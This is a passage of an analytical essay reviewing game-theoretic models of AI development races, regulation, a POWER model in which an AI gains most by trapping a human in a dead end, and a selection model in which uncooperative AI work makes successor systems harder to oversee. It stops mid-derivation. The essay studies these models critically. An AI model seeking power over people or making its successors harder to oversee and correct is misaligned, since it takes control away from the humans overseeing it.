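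Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that if they were 95% selfish instead, the result might change. In the fish farm example, suppose a farmer values a dollar for any other farmer at five cents. Running the filter saves the other 999 farms $999, which the farmer values at about $50, less than the filter's net cost of $299. With 10,000 farms on the lake, each still losing $1 to each polluter, the same farmer would value the benefit at about $500 and keep the filter on. A little concern for others can therefore change a person's choice when the harm is spread over many people, as it would be in an AI catastrophe. However, the farmers who care least make the most money, and in a harsh enough market they buy out the rest.

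States have controlled some dangerous technologies. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led states to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention was less successful, because the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Rules for military AI are at an early stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade but still disagree about whether any rules should be binding.

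Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on the use of AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. This is a serious problem for rules that keep humans in every decision, but less so for a rule that guarantees people food and land, if the growth figures above are even roughly right.

AI might make agreements easier. Hammond and colleagues suggest that it could find compromises that people would miss, act as a mediator and check that everyone keeps their promises. They also warn that actors will use AI to gain an advantage over others, and that AI systems could solve our disputes but then have more complicated ones of their own. Copies of the same model may find it easier to coordinate, because each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice. Two firms that used the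 same model might both test for that reason, but two petrol stations might use the same reasoning to keep their prices high.

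## Game models of an AI race

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can only test its system or rush it. In a race model, a developer instead chooses how much safety to give up, and that choice depends on the number of competitors and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest race models for AI, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

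### Capability minus safety

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a uniformly random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

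The spread of capability, μ, measures how much a team's capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, the most capable possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the least capable possible team taking none. When μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

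If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all the teams face the same decision, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has the same effect on its score as raising its capability by ε, so its capability in effect lies between ε and μ + ε. The team has swapped a thin slice at the bottom of the range, where it almost never won, for an equally thin slice above the top, where it always wins. Its chance of winning therefore rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The cost is that the AI is less safe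 by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost balance:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,se = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If μ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses total safety. This matches the published solution, and a larger change in either direction would also leave a team worse off. When μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 if there are two of them and 0.2 if there are five, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

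### Why knowing more can be worse

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (total safety). When e is 1, this is x/n. If μ is also 1, uninformed teams choose 1/n, and a team that knows its own capability is less careful than that unless it has the highest possible capability.

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if the leader wins, so cutting safety is better for the runner-up if Δ is less than es. To prevent this, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e. The gap averages μ/(n + 1), so when μ and e are both 1, the winner's average safety level is 1/3 with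 two teams and 1/6 with five.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams are uninformed. An uninformed team that skimps on safety usually gains nothing, because a small reduction in safety changes the winner in only a few of the possible races. A runner-up that can see the leader knows exactly how much safety to give up, and the leader has to give up some in response.

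The model above is weak grounds for developers to hide their progress, because it assumes that the slightest lead wins outright. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology and varies the race's "decisiveness", or how strongly a lead determines the winner. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn about their rivals' progress, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

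*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. The worry is that it may not wait if it is capable and the rivalry is very hostile.

### Enmity and the cost of a disaster

Nobody has estimated μ or e for real developers, and only n is easy to count. The model also assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

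Enmity depends on both how hostile the teams are and how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −9. If we rescale these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and the team's own success is still worth 1, a rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is only 0.1. With μ at 1, as many as ten uninformed teams would choose total safety. Even with public information, two teams would run a risk of about 10% rather than 67%.

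The alarming figures in the table therefore apply to teams that consider losing the race at least half as bad as a disaster. People who expect a disaster to kill everyone would rarely hold that view, unless they also expect a rival's victory to be horrific. But every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, while real developers disagree about this. A team that wrongly thinks its AI is safe will cut corners however much it fears a disaster.

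*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium because a disaster would be so damaging. In its model, each country can either pause completely or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms share a risk of disaster, and the risk grows as they advance the technology. When this risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, as in a stag hunt. If firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the others will quit first. Information helps in this model because it is about whether a rival has stopped, not how capable it is. A treaty could let inspectors check whether a firm has stopped without revealing its capabilities.

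### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Teams compete in pairs to complete a fixed number of development steps. Safe teams take precautions that reduce their earnings. Unsafe teams skip them and work v times as fast, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything they earned. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

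In a short race for a huge prize, the smaller payments along the way hardly matter, and we can derive the main result by ignoring them. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so finishing v times as fast makes the prize worth v times as much. Let the whole prize be worth 1 per round to a team working at normal speed. Two safe teams share it and get 1/2 each, while two unsafe teams expect (1 − p)v/2 each. Both do better in a safe race if

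$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team wins the whole prize and expects (1 − p)v, and the safe team gets nothing. If half the population is safe, a safe team averages 1/4 and an unsafe one averages 3(1 − p)v/4. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

Han and colleagues usually set v at 1.5, which gives thresholds of 33% and 78%.

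| Risk of a setback | Better for the teams | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe race | Unsafe behaviour | Lowers their payoffs |
| 33% to 78% | Safe race | Unsafe behaviour | Raises their payoffs |
| Above 78% | Safe race | Safe behaviour | Little or none |

With more than two teams in each race, the middle zone grows and the bottom one disappears, because it is more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win. In very long races, where steady income matters more than the final prize, safe behaviour spreads more easily. It can spread even when the teams would do better by taking risks. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

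The claim that regulation can do harm depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. If we counted total payoffs instead, two unsafe teams would share the same prize as two safe ones but risk losing it, so a safe race would always be better for both. Getting useful technology sooner is worth something, but in the model an AI that arrives in two-thirds of the time is worth 50% more, and nobody has measured whether that is true.

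The model also assumes that setbacks harm only the racing teams. Han and colleagues show that the results for short races still hold if a team's competitors share the setback, but most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders. With v at 1.5 and p at 20%, an unsafe race gives each team 1.2 times the payoff of a safe one. If each setback also harmed the public by more than a safe team's entire payoff, the unsafe race would be worse overall.

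*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later paper from the same group, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour discourages useful innovation in the low-risk zone. Punishing only teams that break a voluntary promise to be safe avoids this and still reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone.

Han and colleagues assumed all the numbers in the 2019 model, including the speed advantage and a prize 2,500 times the income available in each round. They turned to modelling because data on the race were hard to get. Most models in this field also assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that AI development need not work this way, for example if laboratories share safety tests or agree to share very large profits.

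### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this race on 338 people, who played online in pairs as rival companies. In each round, the unsafe option moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 units of the game's currency. Winners risked losing everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

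Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were not significantly more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in response by about 1.9. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but that effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests failed.

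They also fitted the selection strength of an evolutionary model to the results. This parameter measures how reliably players copy a more successful strategy. The best fit was 0.01, compared with 2 in their reference version of the model. At 0.01, a player comparing their own strategy with one that earns 50 units more would switch 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Behaviour this noisy would make the thresholds in the table above less sharp. However, the estimate comes from online volunteers playing for small stakes, and the directors of AI companies may respond more strongly to success.

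*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the experiment with frontier language models as players and finds that their strategies are more extreme than people's. Estimates from human players may therefore poorly predict a race in which AI systems make the decisions.

### Charging for cooperation

Regulation needs an enforcer, and no government has authority over every developer. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a mechanism that laboratories would join voluntarily. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their actions do to others, as a carbon tax does.

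Kapelko starts from a model that Tan published in 2025. Deploying an AI costs I and brings in V if it is safe, which has probability π. The laboratory that deploys first gets a share 1 − S of V and its rival gets S. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D:

$$\text{leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage is the same in both expressions, so it does not affect a laboratory's choice between leading and following. Leading is better if V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but the leader expects to gain overall only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). For example, if I is 1, D is 20, S is 0.2 and π is 0.8, these thresholds are about 2.1 and 7.8. When V is between the two thresholds, each laboratory races to deploy although even the winner expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "Suicide Region".

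Kapelko's matchmaker would pair laboratories that could gain from sharing computing power and data. If a deal raises the value of their projects by a fraction k − 1, and this value normally grows at a rate g, each laboratory reaches deployment about (k − 1)/g years sooner. A 5% gain when growth is 50% a year saves about a tenth of a year. That leaves less time for safety research, so the matchmaker charges the pair for the extra expected damage:

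$$\text{fee} = \lambda(1-\pi)D \times \frac{2(k-1)}{g}$$

Here λ is the rate at which research finds a way to make the AI safe, so λ(1 − π) is the rate at which more time would raise the probability of safety. The fees pay for alignment research, which raises λ.

Kapelko proves that this scheme closes the Suicide Region in finite time if the money goes to the right research. The region eventually closes without the scheme too if nobody deploys first, so the scheme only speeds this up. In the example above, the region closes when π reaches 98.3%. If λ starts at 0.4 a year, this takes about 10.2 years with no fund, 5.9 years if the fund adds 0.1 to λ every year, and 4.7 years if it adds 0.2. The scheme therefore has to start before any laboratory is close to deploying.

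Some alignment research also makes AI more capable, which brings deployment closer. Kapelko calls research that doesn't do this "orthogonal", a use of the word unrelated to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, the fund can't win, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the money advances capabilities, a very large number of deals is counterproductive.

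The leak is the share of a grant that ends up improving capabilities. Kapelko proposes measuring it with the correlations that Ren and colleagues calculated between safety benchmarks and general capability. But those correlations compare the test scores of 26 models, not how grants are used. Some are also negative, while the leak must lie between 0 and 1.

A more serious difficulty is that laboratories will accept a deal only if they gain more from it than they pay in fees. Both amounts are proportional to k − 1, so that factor cancels, and laboratories accept when the average value of the two projects exceeds λ(1 − π)D/g. In the example, with λ at 0.4 and g at 0.5, the threshold is 3.2. Laboratories with projects worth between 2.1 and 3.2 would refuse, although they are in the Suicide Region. If D were 1,000 instead of 20, the average would have to exceed 160. Kapelko assumes that the gains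 from cooperation would far exceed any reasonable fee, but a fee that covered the expected harm from human extinction would deter every laboratory. The laboratories would then at least not speed each other up, but the fund would get no money.

Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure D or the effect of lost time, and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon. Kapelko also notes that government programmes could ignore the scheme and that a sudden breakthrough could come too quickly for it to work. The thresholds leave out the value of waiting while safety research speeds up. Kapelko does not estimate the parameters but suggests sources for most of them, such as surveys of researchers, the market value of AI companies and the results of past spending on alignment.

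### POWER with two agents

All of these models assume rivalry, either as enmity or as a prize that only one side can win. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) examines whether rivalry arises without this assumption, between agents with unrelated goals. It extends Turner and colleagues' POWER, the average value an agent can reach from a state, to a human and an AI that move around a small grid.

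Harris and Suo first draw a random reward function for each agent. The human learns the best policy for its own rewards while the AI moves at random, and this policy then stays fixed. The AI then learns the best response to it, since Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER for every combination of positions on the grid. They then correlate the two agents' POWER values. A positive correlation means that situations that are good on average for one agent's goals tend to be good for the other's.

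If the agents always have identical rewards, the correlation between their POWERs is 1. When their rewards were independent, it was about −0.5 on a grid of nine squares. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre of the grid and the AI was in a corner. The correlation between their POWERs rose to 0 only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

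In a maze with 31 squares, Harris and Suo also varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether they could share a square:

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It made far-sighted agents more opposed, and the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead end.

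The results when agents can share a square look surprising, since neither can block the other. A footnote explains that conflict can still arise because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position, its POWER wouldn't depend on where the other one was, and the correlation in that column would be exactly 0. The opposition therefore comes from assuming that each agent cares where the other goes, and that the AI can adapt to the human but the human can't adapt to the AI. Both assumptions are reasonable for a powerful AI that shares a world with us, but they are much stronger than assuming only that the agents' goals are unrelated.

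A correlation also doesn't measure how much either side loses. In one maze comparison, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction, where it had more options, lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, about 4%. Harris and Suo chose the grids, the random rewards and the AI's initial behaviour, and found that changing that initial behaviour affected the results fairly strongly. They describe their evidence as anecdotal examples from a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

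## A single system of equations for concentration, values and coordination

Most race models end when somebody wins and keep the players' goals fixed. A fuller model would let resources, values and the physical surroundings change together. Frank Peterlein's *The Viable Corridor* (2026) is probably the most explicit attempt to build one. Peterlein, an independent researcher in Berlin, describes the text as a working draft that isn't ready to submit and still needs outside review by a specialist in dynamical systems.

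The model has N agents, which could be AI systems, companies or people. It tracks each agent's share of the resources, the direction of its values, and the health of the physical substrate they all depend on, such as a data centre or a planet. Peterlein calls a state viable if no agent has too large a share, the agents' values agree well enough, and the substrate still works. The "viable corridor" is the set of parameter values for which the system can stay in such states.

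### Ten companies and a brake

Shares of resources follow the replicator equation, so an agent's share grows when its fitness is above the average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here xᵢ is agent i's share, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by share. Peterlein assumes that one agent's fitness exceeds every other agent's by at least δ in every state of the system, and calls this assumption the operational form of instrumental convergence.

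Suppose ten companies that make paperclips with AI each start with 10% of the resources, and one of them has an advantage of 0.2 over each of the others. Its share x then follows dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x). The company holds half of the resources after about 11 time units and 90% after about 22, and the other nine companies' shares approach zero.

A brake can stop this by taking resources from any agent whose share is above a regulatory threshold, at a rate of γ times the excess, and dividing them equally among all the agents. Peterlein means it to represent measures such as antitrust law, progressive taxes and kill switches. The regulatory threshold has to be lower than the share that counts as failure. In an early version the two were equal, so the brake started too late to keep any agent from crossing the failure threshold.

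To find how strong the brake must be, compare the two forces on the leader at the failure threshold. If p is the share that counts as failure and q is the share at which regulation starts, the forces balance when γ has this critical value:

$$\gamma_c \approx \delta \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{p-q}$$

If failure means that the leader holds half of the resources, and regulation starts at 30%, then at the point of failure the leader's share grows at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 while the brake reduces it by 0.2γ. The brake therefore prevents failure if γ is above 0.25. Including the tenth of the confiscated resources that the leader gets back raises this threshold to about 0.28. The leader would settle at about 41% of the resources with γ = 0.5 and about 73% with γ = 0.1.

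The required strength is proportional to δ, so a company with twice the advantage needs a brake twice as strong.

### Values as angles

Each agent's values are a direction on a circle, given by an angle θ. The angles follow the Kuramoto model, which scientists use to explain how fireflies come to flash in unison:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

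The number ωᵢ is the agent's natural frequency, or how fast its angle turns when no other agent influences it. K is the strength of the coupling that pulls each agent towards the others. Peterlein suggests this coupling could represent shared media, public debate or common institutions.

For two agents whose natural frequencies differ by 0.5 radians per time unit, the threshold is K = 0.5. Below it, the faster agent keeps lapping the slower one. When K is 1, they settle 30 degrees apart and then turn at the same rate.

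For a large population, imagine each agent's values as an arrow of length 1 and take the average of the arrows. The length of that average, r, measures coherence. It is 1 when all the arrows point the same way and 0 when they cancel out. Coherence can last only if K is above a critical value that depends on how varied the natural frequencies are. Pluchino, Latora and Rapisarda, in *Changing Opinions in a Changing World*, give the standard results for a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails whose half-width is Δ:

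$$K_c = 2\Delta \qquad\qquad r = \sqrt{1 - K_c/K}$$

If Δ is 0.5, the threshold is 1. A coupling of 4/3 then gives a coherence of 0.5, and a coupling of 2 gives about 0.71. For a normal distribution, the threshold is about 1.6 times the standard deviation. These thresholds are exact only for an infinite population in which everyone influences everyone else.

In the model, weak coupling represents a failure to agree. *Thermodynamics of Emergent Orchestration (TEO)*, an earlier description of the same model, equates it with polarisation or misalignment between agents. Peterlein now avoids the word "polarisation", because r falls to 0 whenever the population has no common direction. It would be 0 both for a society split into two equal camps with opposite values and for one whose values are scattered.

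### Wearing out the substrate

Activity produces waste, such as heat or pollution, in proportion to each agent's share and fitness. The substrate can absorb waste at a rate of up to D. Waste above that rate depletes a finite reserve, S. The health of the substrate, H, starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the reserve runs out. Peterlein multiplies the terms for competition over shares and the movement of values by H, so both processes stop when the substrate collapses.

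In the example of the ten companies, suppose the leader has a fitness of 1.2, the others have a fitness of 1, and each unit of activity produces one unit of waste. Total waste is then 1 + 0.2x, where x is the leader's share. If the substrate can absorb 1.15, the companies begin to damage it when the leader's share passes 75%, after about 16 time units. A reserve of 5 would last a little over 100 more time units. A brake that kept the leader's share below half would prevent the damage, because waste would stay below 1.1.

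### What the simulations found

Peterlein proves that a system can stay viable only if there is some brake, the coupling is above its critical value, and the agents never use up the reserve. This adds little to the definition of viability, which already requires limited concentration, enough coherence and an intact reserve, and Peterlein concedes that the theorem on its own is "close to definitional". It is still a conjecture that a strong enough brake, strong enough coupling and an intact reserve are sufficient for viability.

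The simulations used 50 agents with equal shares at the start, one of which had an advantage of 0.3. A share above 45% or a coherence below 0.5 counted as failure. After 80 time units, the results were:

| Run | Largest share | Coherence | Substrate health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brake, strong coupling, enough capacity | 35% | 0.95 | 1 |
| No brake | 100% | 0.95 | 1 |
| Coupling at half its critical value | 35% | 0.31 | 1 |
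| Twice the waste, a fifth of the capacity | 3% | 0.95 | 0 |

When Peterlein varied the brake, the leader stayed below 45% once γ was above about 0.51, close to the formula's 0.49.

Peterlein also looked for failures caused by interactions between the parts of the model. Across 64 combinations of brake and coupling, the system was viable exactly when both were above their separate thresholds. Peterlein concludes that the axes are separable when the parameters are fixed. But these runs kept the substrate safe, with H fixed at 1, and H is the only variable that the equations for shares and values have in common. Neither equation could affect the other, so the result follows from how Peterlein wrote the model.

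Peterlein represents capability by the advantage δ. A larger advantage makes the leader grow faster and the whole system produce more waste. With the brake and the capacity both at 1.5, the leader passes 45% when δ is about 0.9. Peterlein reports that waste exceeds capacity when δ is about 1.4, but the equations as printed give about 1.05.

At an advantage of 2, the system becomes viable only with both a stronger brake (6) and double the capacity (3). The stronger brake alone fixes the concentration but not the waste, while the added capacity alone fixes the waste but leaves the leader with 62%. Peterlein concludes that growing capability makes a system approach several limits at once, so no single remedy can keep a highly capable system viable.

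That conclusion holds at an advantage of 2, but not at every advantage where both limits are exceeded. The brake acts only on shares above 30%, and a leader with a 30% share and an advantage of 2 already brings total waste to 1.6, so no brake could get it under 1.5. At an advantage of 1.2, the original settings also exceed both limits, but raising the brake to 3 meets both by lowering the leader's share to about 40% and waste to about 1.48. Concentration and waste are therefore connected even when the parameters are fixed, and here the connection helps the regulator because a stronger brake reduces both.

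δ measures one agent's lead over the others. If every agent's fitness rose by the same amount, waste would increase but no agent would gain on the others. Greater capability leads to concentration when one agent pulls ahead, which may or may not happen as AI improves.

Peterlein repeated the test in a separate model with 40 agents and random growth, running each setting 200 times. This model compares a hard budget, which caps activity at what the substrate can absorb, with a soft one that agents can get around. The substrate almost never collapsed under the hard budget, which was close to guaranteed because the cap rules out the excess activity that causes collapse. Under the soft budget, the substrate collapsed more often as capability rose, until it did so in every run. The hard budget did nothing to limit concentration. At high capability and with weak regulation, one agent still came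 to dominate in about 26% of runs.

### Would the model fit any story?

The strongest objection Peterlein raises to the model is that it has enough free choices to produce the paperclip story whatever the facts are. A critic could call it "mathematical dressing for a pre-existing thesis". The objection applies most strongly to Peterlein's further hypothesis that present-day civilisation is in much the same state as an unconstrained paperclip maximizer. The evidence includes rising political polarisation, carbon dioxide levels above 420 parts per million, and the roughly 47.5% of global wealth held by the richest 1% of adults, but none of these measures a parameter of the model. Peterlein considers the critical coupling for a society the weakest part of the argument, because there is no agreed way to measure how widely people's natural frequencies vary.

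Peterlein accepts the objection to the link with civilisation, which is only a hypothesis, but replies that it doesn't apply to the equations or the theorem. Anyone can check by simulation whether the equations behave as described, without taking a view about society. The theorem is conditional, so a critic can reject its assumptions, but anyone who accepts them must also accept the conclusion.

This reply defends the mathematics, but simulating the equations can only reveal mistakes in the algebra or the code. It can't show that the equations were the right ones. The draft's revision history shows how much the choice of equations matters. In an earlier version, agents produced less waste as the substrate's health declined, so an overloaded system slowed down, settled at a health of 0.14, and could never destroy its substrate by its own activity. Peterlein then decided that a blind optimiser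 would not slow down, and made waste independent of health. Collapse now happens whenever waste stays above capacity for long enough.

Peterlein reports both versions and gives a sensible reason for the change. A paperclip maker that ignores everything except paperclips may well run its factories until they fail. But the new version is also odd, because the agents go on producing waste at the full rate after the collapse, and by the end of the overloaded run they have exceeded the reserve 27 times over. Whether the third danger exists in the model depends on one choice about one term, and only observations of a real system could settle which choice is right.

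The equations also hold the capacity D fixed, although people have often raised it, for example through agriculture and better energy efficiency. Peterlein finds this the most unsettling point, because innovation might keep raising the limit faster than the agents approach it. The reply is that physics sets a ceiling somewhere, which is surely true but doesn't show whether we are near it.

Evidence about real AI agents would help more than further simulations. Peterlein intends to provide it in a companion paper, *Quantifying Emergent Utility & Stability in Multi-Agent LLM Ecosystems*. So far, the paper describes a tool that makes language models choose between pairs of options, but reports no results.

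### An advantage is not convergence

Even with good measurements of every parameter, the model would not capture instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with a wide range of final goals, while Peterlein assumes only that a single agent outperforms the rest, for any reason at all. The leading paperclip company might simply have a better product. If convergence were true, the other nine companies would want resources just as much as the leader does, but the model doesn't represent what any company wants or chooses. A company's share grows in the model because its fitness is high.

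*Why the Paperclip Maximizer Fails*, an earlier page from Peterlein's project, uses a different rule. Every agent's fitness is proportional to its own share, so having resources helps an agent get more. This is closer to convergence because it applies to all the agents, whatever their goals. Ten companies with equal shares would stay equal forever, but if one started slightly ahead, it would win. Under the newer rule, the company with the built-in advantage wins, however small its initial share. Both rules end in monopoly, which is presumably why either could seem to capture convergence.

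The model also seems to build in orthogonality. Peterlein doesn't mention the thesis, but fitness doesn't depend on the value angle, so any values can go with any degree of success. This is much stronger than the claim that such combinations are possible, because it makes an agent's values irrelevant to its success. They are also irrelevant to whether the outcome counts as good. A leader with 60% of the resources counts as a failure whether it wants to cure diseases or make paperclips, and fifty agents that all want paperclips have perfect coherence.

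To test convergence, a modeller would have to let an agent's angle affect its behaviour, then check whether agents with very different angles still gather resources. In this model, whether an agent gathers resources can't depend on its angle, because Peterlein has already fixed each agent's fitness.

### Values that never stop turning

In Peterlein's equation, an agent's natural frequency is the speed at which its value orientation turns, although Peterlein describes it as a bias towards a particular orientation. An isolated agent with a frequency of 0.5 turns through every possible orientation and returns to where it started about every 12.6 time units. If it started out wanting paperclips, it would want the opposite halfway through each cycle.

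Pluchino and colleagues saw this difficulty when they adapted the Kuramoto model to public opinion. To keep opinions from repeating in cycles, they replaced the angles with numbers that can grow without limit. They also made people with very different opinions influence each other less, and changed the question to whether people who naturally change their minds at different speeds can come to change at the same speed. That question suits a model of fashions better than a model of final goals.

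Agents with fixed values would all have a natural frequency of 0, which would make the critical coupling 0 as well. Even the weakest influence would then eventually bring almost any mix of values into agreement, including those of a paperclip maker and a hospital agent. But Bostrom's list includes the tendency to preserve one's final goals, and an agent with that tendency would resist the influence. Agreement in the model therefore depends on agents lacking a tendency that instrumental convergence predicts.

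A single angle also describes very little of what an agent values. Peterlein acknowledges that two agents with the same angle may disagree about everything it leaves out. Every agent also has equal influence on the others' values, so a company with 99% of the resources affects them no more than one with almost none.

### Agreement without compatible incentives

Coordination can fail without disagreement about values. The two firms in the prisoner's dilemma may both care only about profit, and they still rush. Traders with quite different aims can cooperate for years because each gains from it. Raising K wouldn't help the firms, because the payoffs make them rush and Peterlein's equation for values doesn't include payoffs.

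*Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions* (Antonioni and Cardillo, 2016) adds payoffs to the Kuramoto model. Each agent either moves towards its neighbours or waits for them to move towards it. Its payoff is its agreement with its neighbours minus the cost of any adjustment it made, and agents tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. If everyone interacts with everyone, a single free rider gets the same agreement as the rest at no cost. Others copy it until nobody adjusts and agreement disappears, which leaves them all worse off than if they had all adjusted.

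Antonioni and Cardillo then placed 1,000 agents on networks with an average of six neighbours each, and half of the agents started out willing to adjust. When adjusting carried a small penalty, agreement emerged once the coupling was strong enough. It broke down again when the coupling was much stronger, because adjustments became faster and more heavily penalised. When the penalty was very large, agreement never emerged. In Peterlein's model, stronger coupling never does any harm, because agents have no reason to let others do the adjusting. Antonioni and Cardillo's agents do have such a reason, so a policy of pushing everyone harder towards common values can undermine agreement in their model.

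Peterlein's model contains something like a coordination failure, but in the substrate rather than the values. In the overloaded run, the reserve lasted only about three time units. By then, the agent with the advantage had just 3% of the resources, and the agents' coherence was 0.95. Fifty nearly equal agents, rather than one dominant agent, had used up something they all needed, like Hardin's herdsmen on their pasture. Any agent that cut its waste by being less active would have had lower fitness and lost ground to the others.

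## Models of selection between cooperative and uncooperative AI

In Peterlein's replicator equation with a brake, the same agents compete throughout. Real developers replace their AI systems every few months and increasingly use the old ones to build the new ones, so a tendency to misbehave could pass from one generation to the next. Two models from 2026 describe when such a tendency would spread. Hendrycks argued that selection generally favours selfish systems, but neither model assumes this.

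### Two pools of labour

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, models the work of building future AI and divides the part done by AI into two pools. Cooperative work makes the next generation easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes it harder. Each kind tends to produce successors that do the same kind of work. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

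Cooperative AI sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, through oversights or a poor understanding of training. EleutherAI calls this leakage, and human developers cause it too. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, on the assumption that careless work makes the next generation less cooperative.

The uncooperative pool also grows by reproducing itself, and a relative reproduction rate of 1 means that it does so as effectively as the cooperative pool. People and cooperative AI limit the uncooperative pool's growth by finding and fixing a share of the misbehaviour, which we call the corrected share, O.

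The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar. AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, so it doubles in about 0.7 units. The model therefore needs no assumption about how fast AI will improve, which is one of the most disputed questions in AI forecasting. The two pools go through the same sequence of shares whether AI labour doubles every five months or every five years.

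A simplified version shows how these quantities interact. Suppose that human labour has become negligible, the two pools reproduce equally well, the corrected share O and the leakage k are constant, and corrected work joins the cooperative pool. Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour. The cooperative pool leaks k(1 − u) and the uncooperative pool reproduces u, but only a fraction 1 − O of each escapes correction. In a steady state, the uncooperative share of new work equals the share that already exists:

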